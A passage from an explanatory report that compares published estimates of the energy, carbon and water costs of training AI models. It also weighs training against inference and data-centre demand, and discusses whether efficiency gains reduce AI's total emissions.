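| Final training runs | 647 | 2,512 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Generating training data | 675 | 2,621 |
| Manufacturing | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 4,251 | 15,887 |

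Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation. The 2026 study gives the share in the 2025 study as about 50%, but the 2025 figures of 680,000 development hours out of 1.65 million give 41%, so the share doubled. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and over 91% for each later stage.

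One of those later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many trial answers and developers reward the ones that pass a check. Reasoning models write long answers, averaging over 10,000 tokens in this case, so the later training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 17 times as much energy as the later training specific to the ordinary version. This was only about 6.5% of the energy used to train the base model that both versions share.

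Some evidence suggests that Olmo 3 is typical. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite an analysis of financial disclosures by Denain and Wu, who estimated that final training runs make up only 10–23% of spending on research and development compute at three major AI companies. However, spending is an imperfect proxy for energy, and company-wide research includes projects that never lead to a released model.

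The two Allen Institute studies also show how strongly water use depends on location. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used about 1.5 times as much electricity as the 7-billion-parameter model, but 4.4 times as much water, because it was trained in Iowa instead of Texas. Both data centres had closed cooling loops, so all the operational water in these studies was used at power stations.

### Life-cycle assessments from France

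A life-cycle assessment is meant to cover a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. Léobet and colleagues assessed the training of Lucie, an open French model with 7 billion parameters. Training took 574,564 GPU-hours and emitted 36.7 grams of CO2 equivalent per GPU-hour, or 21.1 tonnes in total. Operating the cluster accounted for 54% of these emissions, and manufacturing, leaks of cooling fluid and emergency diesel made up the other 46%. That second share is high because French electricity is low-carbon.

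*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which introduced the model, had estimated 12.85 tonnes for the same training, based on a rounded 500,000 GPU-hours and 25.7 grams per GPU-hour. The two estimates differ by 64%, although Léobet and colleagues put the uncertainty of their method at about 20%.

This sensitivity comes partly from assumptions about hardware lifetimes. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making servers and GPUs over ten years, because Jean Zay's operators reuse old machines for lighter work. If they used four years, as the Allen Institute does, Lucie's total emissions would rise to about 27 tonnes.

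The estimate of 76 cubic metres of water for training Lucie looks too high for the on-site evaporation it covers, and it leaves out the larger amount used to generate the electricity. It assigns Lucie 5% of the water that evaporates at the whole site, but 5% was Lucie's share of the H100 section, which uses less than half the site's electricity. Multiplying Lucie's electricity by the site's 0.07 litres per kWh gives about 36 cubic metres. Generating that electricity would take another 450 cubic metres at the French average of 0.86 litres per kWh. A later version of the estimate is planned to include this water.

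Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers a much larger model, Mistral Large 2. The company commissioned Carbone 4 to assess the model, and two other consultancies reviewed the work. The assessment put the footprint at 20,400 tCO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and resource depletion equivalent to 660 kg of antimony, a scarce element used as the common unit. Mistral AI equates this depletion to extracting about 280 kg of gold.

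It is unclear whether the total covers only training or also use of the model. Mistral AI labels it the footprint of training, but also says it applies "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*, a news report, took it to include both training and 18 months of operation. Mistral AI released Large 2 only about six months before the January 2025 cut-off, so the 18 months cannot all refer to public use of that model. Carbone 4 says electricity for training and inference was the main source of emissions, which also suggests the assessment included some use. Mistral AI's announcement gives no energy total to help settle this.

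### Estimating a frontier run from outside

Outsiders have to guess some of the figures needed to calculate the footprint of most frontier models. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) started from an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 57 million hours on A100 GPUs. They calculated that this used 32.8 GWh of energy and caused about 15,000 tonnes of carbon emissions, a fifth of them from manufacturing the hardware. They assumed that the chips ran at maximum power, and they used the average US grid because the developers work in the United States.

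They estimate manufacturing emissions at 58 grams per GPU-hour, over four times the Allen Institute's rate. They assumed servers with four GPUs instead of eight, so each GPU accounts for a larger share of its server's manufacturing emissions. At 58 grams, manufacturing would add about 1,800 tonnes to Llama 3.1 405B's emissions instead of 400. That would be 12–16% of the total for training in Texas and most of the total in France.

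Compute gives another way to estimate a run. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Morrison, Na and colleagues, so the largest took about

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 times as much. If xAI's chips did the same amount of computation per kWh, training used 380–530 GWh and emitted about 130,000–180,000 tonnes at the Texas carbon intensity. These figures are only a rough extrapolation. Newer chips would lower them, while long periods of reinforcement learning could raise them, because chips often compute less efficiently when generating text than in ordinary training.

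The table brings together the published estimates.

| Model or project | Energy (GWh) | Carbon (tCO2e) | Water (m³) | Method and scope | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2019 | 0.66 | 284 | no estimate | GPU power and converted search time, electricity only | Wrong hardware and model size, far too high |
| Noor, 2022 | 0.06 | 36.5 | no estimate | Whole project including flights, no manufacturing | Assumed chip speed and power |
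| BLOOM, 2022 | 0.69 | 50.5 | no estimate | Final run, idle power and manufacturing | Manufacturing data from similar equipment |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 21.6 | 8,930 | no estimate | Final run, maximum GPU power | Overhead, with true energy perhaps 28–39 GWh |
| OLMo series, 2025 | 1.4 | 493 | 2,769 | Measured GPU power, development and manufacturing | Omits power for the rest of the server |
| Olmo 3, 2026 | 12.3 | 4,251 | 15,887 | As for OLMo, plus server power and data generation | Server power estimated, not measured |
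| Lucie 7B, 2026 | 0.52 | 21.1 | 76, on site only | Metered cluster, one run and manufacturing | About 20%, plus hardware lifetimes |
| Mistral Large 2, 2025 | not given | 20,400 | 281,000 | Reviewed life-cycle assessment | May include use as well as training |
| GPT-4, outside estimate | 32.8 | about 15,000 | no estimate | Final run and manufacturing | Hardware, hours and location all inferred |

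The carbon column is a poor way to rank these models because its figures differ in scope as well as size. Olmo 3's total is larger than BLOOM's partly because it includes emissions from nearly 7 million GPU-hours of experiments and failed runs, and partly because electricity is more carbon-intensive in Texas than in France.

### What developers do not disclose

Meta publishes more than most of its competitors, including the GPU-hours that let anyone redo the calculation with a different grid or overhead. But Morrison, Na and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama reports estimated neither water use nor the environmental impact of model development. They also found that developers of proprietary models typically document no energy use or environmental impact. Without the chip-hours, average power and location, outsiders can estimate a training run's footprint only to within a factor of several.

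Manufacturing data are also scarce, though some now exist. Morrison and colleagues (2026) write that GPU makers do not disclose the impact of their products. But Léobet and colleagues used a figure of 164 kg for an H100 from an Nvidia carbon summary, while warning that the summary's scope is partial. That figure is close to the 150 kg Luccioni and colleagues had used as a lower bound for the older A100. Mistral AI says there is still no reliable inventory for GPUs, even though they account for a significant part of its total.

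Developers could fill some of these gaps without revealing how they build their models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell ask them to publish at least a multiplier for the resources used in development relative to the final runs. For Olmo 3 it would be about 4.6 in GPU-hours, and the Allen Institute could calculate it from its ordinary computing logs.

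## How much of AI's environmental burden comes from training?

Even for the largest models, the final training run uses only a small part of the electricity that AI consumes. Experiments and failed runs use several times as much as the final run. Inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, probably uses more than both together. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) concludes that the balance of AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". The report gives no percentages, but a rough estimate is possible.

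### Final runs, experiments and everyday use

The United Nations University estimated in June 2026 that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026). A terawatt-hour is 1,000 GWh. About 20% of this, or 90 TWh, went to AI. The IEA's figures imply about 150 TWh for data centres it calls AI-focused, which it identifies by the large number of AI chips they contain.

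If five developers had each trained one model in 2025 using the 380–530 GWh of electricity estimated earlier for Grok 4, their final runs would have used 1.9–2.7 TWh in total. If electricity use follows spending, Denain and Wu's 10–23% share for final runs implies that all the research and development behind those five models would have used 8–27 TWh.

| Use of electricity, 2025 | TWh | Share of AI's total |
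|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.9–2.7 | 1–3% |
| Experiments, failed runs and other research | 6–24 | 4–27% |
| Everything else, mainly inference | the rest | 71–94% |

The last row also includes training by smaller developers and AI systems unrelated to chatbots, such as those that recommend videos.

The share for final runs is fairly certain to be low, since ten runs of that size instead of five would still account for only 3–6%. The share for experiments is much less certain. With ten runs, research and development as a whole would account for 11–59%, and at the top of that range it would use more electricity than inference. The IEA's conclusion is therefore likely to be correct, but it is hard to confirm without figures from the developers.

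### How many requests equal one training run?

For a single model, training's share of the burden depends on how much people use the model. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as use does, so the two take equal computation once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point at about 45 trillion. At 500 tokens per request, counting the question and the answer, that is about 90 billion requests.

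A calculation from electricity gives a similar result. At 600 watts per GPU, Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours used 18.5 GWh. The IEA puts a text request to a large mixture-of-experts model at 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) of GPU electricity:

18.5 billion Wh ÷ 0.31 Wh ≈ 60 billion requests

The IEA's other figures range from 0.05 Wh, for a text request to a 70-billion-parameter model, to about 50 Wh, for an agent that reasons through a task in several steps. The table assumes a service that handles a billion requests a day. The last column is for a training run 14 times larger, about the size of Grok 4's.

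| GPU electricity per request | Requests to match Llama 3.1 405B's training | Time needed | Time needed for a run 14 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Wh | 370 billion | 1 year | 14 years |
| 0.31 Wh | 60 billion | 2 months | 2.3 years |
| 50 Wh | 370 million | 9 hours | 5 days |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the request figures come from other models. Both numbers in the division leave out cooling and other overhead, so including them should not change the result much. Including development would change it more. If Meta's experiments and failed runs added proportionally as much as the Allen Institute's did for Olmo 3, the 60 billion requests would become about 275 billion.

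A popular model can therefore pass its break-even point within months, while an unpopular one may never reach it. A model that receives 10,000 requests a day would take more than 16,000 years to reach 60 billion.

Short text requests are also unlikely to cause most of the growth in electricity use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, about as much as training eight to ten models of Grok 4's size. It reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, and more people are using them.

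### Data centres as a whole, and AI's part

The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. This is 8% above the UN University's estimate. Consumption grew by 17% during the year, and by 50% in AI-focused data centres.

The UN University calculated that generating the 448 TWh emitted 189 million tonnes of CO2 and consumed 4.5 trillion litres of water. That is 10 litres of water per kWh, over three times the rate that Morrison, Na and colleagues used for Iowa, and it excludes the water that data centres use for cooling. A gap this large probably comes from different ways of counting water use, for example in how much of a reservoir's evaporation is assigned to hydroelectricity.

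If AI accounts for 20% of the UN University's total, it emits about 38 million tonnes of CO2. Other estimates are of the same order. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) gives a range of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for AI systems in 2025. Allianz Trade's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026) attributes 15–20% of data centres' electricity and 43–60 million tonnes of emissions to AI, but its emissions figure includes making the equipment. By any of these estimates, the 130,000–180,000 tonnes calculated earlier for training Grok 4 is about half a percent of AI's yearly emissions or less.

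### The Harvard study of American data centres

In a November 2026 study, a Harvard-led team estimated the energy use and emissions of 403 "hyperscale" data centres, the largest class, in the United States. They used 82 TWh and emitted 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 between May 2024 and April 2025 by the team's estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) compared those emissions with Denmark's yearly emissions.

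The team's final paper, published in *Nature Sustainability*, reported much lower emissions than its two earlier versions. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 52 million tonnes. A June preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), reported 45 million.

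| Version | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million tonnes) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February draft | about 93 | over 52 | 0.56 |
| June preprint | about 83 | 45 | 0.545 |
| Published in November | 82 | 25.7 | 0.31 |

Between June and November the electricity estimate hardly changed, so nearly all of the reduction came from a lower carbon intensity. This also reverses a finding in the February draft, which said that these data centres ran on electricity 52% more carbon-intensive than the national average of 0.369 kg per kWh. The published totals imply a carbon intensity below that average.

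The lower figure fits the fuel mix better. The June preprint attributed about 38% of the electricity to natural gas and 15% to coal. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses emission factors of 0.537 kg per kWh for gas and 0.025 for a low-carbon mix, and its figure for an even blend of coal and gas implies 0.965 for coal. With those factors, the data centres' electricity would emit about 0.36 kg per kWh. Even that estimate is on the high side, because the factors cover each fuel's whole life cycle.

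The study provides little information about AI specifically, because hyperscale data centres also store files, run websites and handle online shopping, and the team did not separate out AI's share. The study period also ended before most of the AI build-out. IEA satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in the 18 months before the agency's 2026 report.

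### Why projections for 2030 disagree

The IEA and the UN University expect data centres to use almost the same amount of electricity in 2030, at 950 and 935 TWh respectively. But the UN University projects 399 million tonnes of CO2 for that year, while the IEA projects about 350 million for 2035, when data centres are expected to use more electricity. The projections differ in emissions per unit of electricity. The IEA's 2024 emissions figure comes from its *AI and climate change*, and its 2035 electricity projection comes from Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*.

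| Estimate | Year | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million tonnes) | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2024 | 415 | 180 | 0.43 |
| IEA | 2035 | 1,193 | 350 | 0.29 |
| UN University | 2025 | 448 | 189 | 0.42 |
| UN University | 2030 | 935 | 399 | 0.43 |

The UN University's projection in effect assumes that data centres' electricity gets no cleaner. That looks pessimistic for the world's grids as a whole, because the carbon intensity of electricity should fall by 3.6% a year between 2025 and 2027, according to IEA figures in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026). If the carbon intensity of data centres' electricity fell at that rate until 2030, the UN University's total would drop from 399 to about 330 million tonnes.

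But new data centres may not run on the average electricity mix. In the IEA's main scenario, as summarised in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), renewables meet 45% of the growth in data centres' demand to 2035, gas 25% and nuclear 20%. Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, cites an analysis of selected large American projects that get 70% of their power from fossil fuels. Joshi is a critic of the industry, and the selected projects may not be typical, but the IEA also expects developers to install 15–27 GW of gas generators at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It says such sites need 30–70% more generating capacity than their demand. Excluding this spare capacity, generators running all year would emit roughly 40 to 100 million tonnes, using the factor of 0.537 for gas. A low-carbon supply of the same size would emit 2 to 5 million tonnes.

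Projections differ even more because some include emissions from manufacturing. The IEA counts only emissions from electricity, whereas Allianz Trade also counts embodied emissions, which it expects to make up nearly half of data centres' footprint by 2030. Allianz projects 643 million tonnes in 2030 if grids get no cleaner and 329 million on an ambitious path. The higher figure is 244 million tonnes above the UN University's. Embodied emissions would explain that whole gap if they made up only 38% of Allianz's total.

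Forecasters also have to estimate how many of the planned data centres companies will build. The IEA bases its projection on expected server shipments, which keeps it well below the sum of announced projects, because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit construction. In Texas, large electricity users, mainly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW by January 2026, although the state's record demand is 85 GW. Those projects cannot all go ahead at once. In the highest scenario of the IEA's 2025 report, data centres' electricity consumption tripled between 2024 and 2030 to about 1,250 TWh. At today's carbon intensity, that would emit about 130 million tonnes more CO2 than the main projection. The agency now considers such rapid growth less likely before 2030 and more likely afterwards.

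Projections for AI alone differ more. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) matches AI-oriented data centres with their local grids and on-site generators, and estimates that operating them emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 and will emit 68.7 million in 2030. The UN University expects AI to account for 40% of data centres' energy use by 2030, which implies emissions of 160 million tonnes.

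### How much power will the largest training run need?

A training run can use a small share of AI's yearly electricity and still strain a local grid, because it uses that electricity at one or a few sites over a few months. If Grok 4's training had lasted 100 days, it would have drawn 160–220 MW on average.

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and the IEA reports that leading AI chips do 30–40% more computation per unit of energy each year. If both trends continue and runs stay the same length, the power needed for the largest run would grow 3.6- to 3.8-fold a year, reaching 2–3 GW in 2027 and 7–13 GW in 2028. Longer runs would need less power, and a 200-day run would need half as much.

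The estimate for 2028 is probably too high. The IEA expects the world to add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, so a single run would need a third to two thirds of a year's supply. Training compute will probably have to grow more slowly before then, unless developers run their chips for much longer or combine several years' worth of hardware.

### A small share of world emissions

Burning fuel emitted about 35,000 million tonnes of CO2 worldwide in 2024, according to the IEA. Data centres accounted for 180 million tonnes, or 0.5% of that, and the estimates for AI in 2025 correspond to 0.1–0.2%. The IEA expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

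The IEA expects data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in global electricity use to 2030. Carbon Brief points out that this is less than the growth from air conditioning (651 TWh) or electric vehicles (838 TWh), and far less than the growth from industry (1,936 TWh). Other sectors therefore offer larger potential cuts in world emissions than data centres, and training runs are only part of data centre demand.

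Critics reply that AI's current share of emissions is a poor guide because AI is growing while emissions need to shrink. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, an Öko-Institut report for Greenpeace, notes that the Paris climate agreement requires global emissions to fall by around 40% between 2020 and 2030. Joshi argues that AI's life-cycle emissions may already exceed those of all international aviation, which emits several hundred million tonnes a year. That is far above the estimates for AI given here. His evidence on new power stations is stronger. Among projects waiting to connect to American grids, the fossil-fuel share of proposed generating capacity rose from 26% in August 2024 to 51% two years later. He also reports that Anthropic agreed in November 2026 to buy 1.7 GW of fossil-fuelled generators, which would emit about 6 million tonnes a year, more than 30 times the estimate for training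 Grok 4.

A world average also hides how concentrated data centres are. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the United States, more than half in Japan and up to a fifth in Malaysia. Virginia, Iowa and Ohio accounted for about half of the total in the Harvard study, according to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026).

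National forecasts can change quickly too. In July 2025 the British government forecast that AI would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes in 2035. *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026) showed that this forecast implied electricity emitting under 2 grams of CO2 per kWh, less than a tenth of the 25 grams used above for a low-carbon mix. The government then raised its upper estimate to a total of 123 million tonnes for 2025 to 2035, or 3.4% of the country's emissions (Bambridge, 2026, *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*). The yearly average over those 11 years is about 80 times the original figure for 2035.

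## Do efficiency gains reduce the total burden?

According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though the energy per task was falling at least tenfold a year. People are giving AI more and harder tasks. Critics conclude that efficiency cannot make ever larger models sustainable, while some engineers have expected efficiency gains to eventually outweigh the growth in use.

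### The case against "bigger is better"

Researchers raised this concern before ChatGPT was released. A year after Strubell and colleagues published their emissions estimates, Roy Schwartz and colleagues argued in *Green AI* (2020) that researchers should judge methods by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big, and urged developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before building them. Morand and colleagues describe how Green AI soon became its own research field.

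In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue that the field values scale too highly, though they accept that it is sometimes useful. In their view, compute grows faster than performance, many useful tasks don't need large models, and scale gives a few companies too much power.

By one calculation, the size of large models doubles every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory has barely changed in a decade. In 2013, a gaming console could have done the computation for training a leading model in a day. By 2020, the largest training runs had outgrown the world's biggest supercomputers. Neil Thompson and colleagues analysed 1,527 papers and estimated that reducing the error rate on ImageNet to 5% would take 567 times more compute.

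A 567-fold increase is steep but in line with the scaling laws, and developers of language models have kept making increases like it. At fivefold growth a year, it takes about four years. Varoquaux and colleagues add that scores on many benchmarks level off as models grow, and that scores vary as much among models of similar size as among models of different sizes. This is good evidence that data and training methods matter too. It doesn't show that progress at the frontier has levelled off, since scores on Epoch AI's index have risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared.

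The evidence on small models is more convincing. A model that uses 0.7 GB of memory is good at finding objects in photographs, and one that uses 1 GB is good at outlining organs in medical scans. For tables of business data, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and train much faster. In one study of epilepsy patients, simple logistic regression predicted seizures after treatment as well as deep learning did. A robot that learned to serve dishes used ResNet18, the same small network used in many of the double descent experiments. But these are all narrow tasks with well-defined answers, so these results don't show that a small model could replace a large one for writing software or answering open-ended questions.

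The argument about the concentration of power would hold even if all the electricity were clean. An H100 chip costs up to $40,000, and young AI companies pay cloud providers as much as 80–90% of their early funding. Three large cloud companies in turn supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of recent findings, Anthropic's bill for computing and the facilities behind it was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Cheap open models have made AI easier to use, but few organisations can afford to train a leading one.

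Some of the paper's environmental figures now look too low or too high. It gives 550 tonnes as the most carbon that training a language model had emitted, although Meta had already disclosed 8,930. It also repeats an IEA projection that data centres and AI would use 1,000 TWh in 2026. Even allowing for the cryptocurrency included in that projection, it looks too high. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and another year of 17% growth would bring them to about 570.

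### A forecast that training emissions would shrink

David Patterson and colleagues at Google, who had corrected the 626,000-pound figure, made the opposing case in a 2022 paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They expected leaner models, newer chips, better data centres and cleaner electricity to outpace growth if the whole field adopted them. As evidence, they reported that AI's share of Google's energy use had stayed constant. But Google's total energy use was rising, so the amount used for AI was rising too.

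The forecast has not come true so far. Training BLOOM took 0.69 GWh in 2022, Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 28–39 GWh in 2024, and the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025 is 380–530 GWh. Developers bought more efficient chips, but training compute for frontier models grew fivefold a year. Emissions per operation would have to fall by 80% a year to keep the largest training run's emissions constant, but better chips reduce the energy per operation by only 23–29%.

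Training emissions may still level off, because the supply of chips and power probably can't support fivefold growth for much longer. If they do, scarcity would be a bigger cause than efficiency.

### Why a falling price is not a falling energy bill

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give more recent evidence for optimism. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

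Varoquaux and colleagues report the opposite trend, with the cost of a single query growing over two decades. The two findings are compatible because Varoquaux and colleagues looked at the leading models of each year, while Roodman and Bye held the quality of the answer fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) makes a similar distinction, finding that running benchmarks costs as much as before or more because larger models offset the fall in prices. A user who always switches to the newest model gets better answers but may save nothing.

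Price is also a poor measure of energy use. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model reaches a new level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Losing that premium lowers the price without saving any electricity. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic helped push token prices down in 2026, while the cost of renting GPUs went up.

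Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. The $40,000 price of an H100, spread over four years of constant use, comes to $1.14 an hour. On the higher estimate for Meta's training run, the GPU uses about 1.25 kWh an hour, including overhead, which costs 12.5 cents at an assumed 10 cents per kWh. Doubling its energy use would raise the hourly cost by only about 10%.

The IEA's estimate of energy per task is more direct, and a tenfold yearly fall is close to a 13-fold one. Energy per task has therefore probably dropped very quickly, but neither figure measures the change in total energy use.

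### What happened to training in practice

Morand and colleagues examined whether better hardware, software and electricity had reduced the impact of training a model. They found enough information to assess 234 of the 897 notable models in Epoch AI's database. For 131 of these, they multiplied training time by the number of chips. For the other 103, they divided the training compute by the chip's speed, which they assumed was 27% of its maximum, the typical value among the models they could check. The rest of the calculation followed their GPT-4 estimate, using the electricity mix of each developer's country.

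Energy use, carbon emissions and metal depletion all rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips did far more computation per watt by the end of the period, but models trained on the more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total.

The individual estimates are rough. The method puts BLOOM's carbon footprint at 220 tonnes instead of about 50, mostly because it assumes the wrong electricity mix. But errors of this kind are unlikely to have produced the upward trend, which also holds under different assumptions about how fully the chips were used. Release date explains only about a third of the variation in the models' carbon footprints, and developers still release small models alongside very large ones.

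Their test of software efficiency is less convincing. They measure training compute per parameter, which they expect better software to lower, and find that it stayed level or rose. But compute per parameter is roughly six times the number of training tokens, so it rises whenever developers train a model on more text. By this measure, Chinchilla was nearly five times less efficient than Gopher, although it used about the same compute and performed better. The test mainly reflects the move towards smaller models trained on more text.

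They also simulated a 25% yearly cut in the carbon intensity of electricity from 2019 onwards. Emissions still rose, even though carbon intensity would be 82% lower for a model released in 2025. The cleanest grids still emit 15–20 grams per kWh, roughly a twentieth of the US average, so moving from the average US grid to one of these would cut emissions by a factor of about 20, but only once. If the energy for the largest run grew 3.7-fold a year, as the trends in compute and chip efficiency imply, growth would cancel that reduction in under two and a half years.

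Buying more efficient chips sooner adds to the environmental impact of manufacturing. Manufacturing accounted for a median of 23% of the models' carbon footprints and nearly all of their metal depletion, and newer graphics cards take more resources to make. Morand and colleagues call this impact shifting, because the damage moves from power stations to mines and factories.

### Rebound, or growth that would have happened anyway?

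A rebound effect occurs when an efficiency gain causes more use, which cancels part or all of the saving. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who studied coal in nineteenth-century Britain.

Suppose the energy per task falls to a third and the number of tasks rises fourfold:

4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33

Total energy use rises by a third, but this alone does not show a rebound, because the number of tasks might have risen without any gain in efficiency. The table keeps the same outcome and varies what would have happened without that gain. Energy use is measured relative to a starting value of 1.

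| Growth in tasks without the efficiency gain | Energy use without the gain | Energy use with it | Share of the expected saving lost to rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 | 150% |
| Twofold | 2.00 | 1.33 | 50% |
| Threefold | 3.00 | 1.33 | 17% |
| Fourfold | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0% |

The efficiency gain increased energy use only in the top row. In the other rows it reduced energy use, even though the total still rose over time. To tell the rows apart, we need to know how much people would have used AI without the gain, which nobody can observe directly.

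The correlation Morand and colleagues found between efficient chips and high energy use does not show that one causes the other. Chips improve and training runs grow every year, so efficiency and energy use would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The paper mostly describes its results as "consistent with" a rebound, which is fair, although one of its headings calls the effect prevalent in AI.

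Varoquaux and colleagues give a historical example. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet showed that a few GPUs could do better than tens of thousands of ordinary processors. This could have made training cheap for everyone, but developers instead used more and more GPUs for longer and longer. Some rebound over such a long period is almost certain, since nobody could afford to train today's models on the chips of 2012, though we can't tell from this example how large the rebound was.

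Efficiency has also held total energy use nearly level before. Morand and colleagues cite Eric Masanet and colleagues, who found that data centres' energy use rose by only about 5% between 2012 and 2018 while demand for computing grew exponentially. Operators had moved their work into larger, more efficient buildings. That period is over, but it shows that efficiency does not always backfire.

Demand has recently grown much faster. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did the equivalent of about 15 times as many tasks of the old kind. This rough figure assumes that all their electricity went to inference. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, major providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue. The rest of the growth must have come from users giving AI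 more or harder work. Cheaper tasks probably encouraged this, but so did better models, which can do things that earlier ones could not.

Phillips reports that token use surged as prices fell, while growth in spending slowed sharply, most of all among the businesses that used AI most. This is some evidence that demand responds to price, though perhaps less strongly than the term "Jevons paradox" suggests. A better test would compare the energy used by customers who got a price cut with that used by similar customers who did not.

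While chips are scarce, efficiency may not reduce energy use even in the short run. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work. If operators run every chip they can get, the number of chips largely determines electricity use, and better software mainly increases output. Rising GPU rental prices suggest that this is roughly what is happening now.

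### Do AI's climate benefits cancel its costs?

Technology companies often reply that AI will help cut emissions elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That equals about 3,600 TWh, three times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2035.

However, this saving is only potential and depends on removing barriers to wider use. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption. The IEA also expects AI to speed up economic growth, which could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The percentages have slightly different bases, but this extra demand could cancel most or all of the saving.

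Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, examined the most prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence at all. Most of the claims were about what he calls traditional AI, such as systems that classify images, but the growth in energy use comes mainly from generative tools such as ChatGPT. He found no case in which a consumer generative tool had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

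Badly sourced claims can still be true, and a survey of prominent claims may miss well-documented savings that nobody advertises. The mismatch between the two kinds of AI is a more serious problem for the companies' argument. The IEA's examples include monitoring electrical transformers for faults and optimising factory processes, and much of this work resembles the narrow tasks for which Varoquaux and colleagues recommend small models. If small models can do it, the world could have most of the savings without most of the new data centres, so the savings do not justify building them. General-purpose models might still help engineers save energy in ways that a search for existing claims would miss, but that would need separate evidence. Joshi also points out that fossil-fuel companies use AI to find and extract more fuel, and a fair account would have to subtract the resulting emissions from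 any savings.

### What each remedy changes

Emissions from AI's electricity are the product of three quantities:

emissions = number of tasks × energy per task × emissions per kWh

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | What regulators, and perhaps customers, know | Emissions, until someone acts on the information |
| The Antalya AI pledge | Emissions per kWh, if countries keep it | Number of tasks |
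| Siting and clean power | Emissions per kWh | Number of tasks, energy per task, manufacturing |
| Smaller models | Energy per task | Number of tasks, emissions per kWh |

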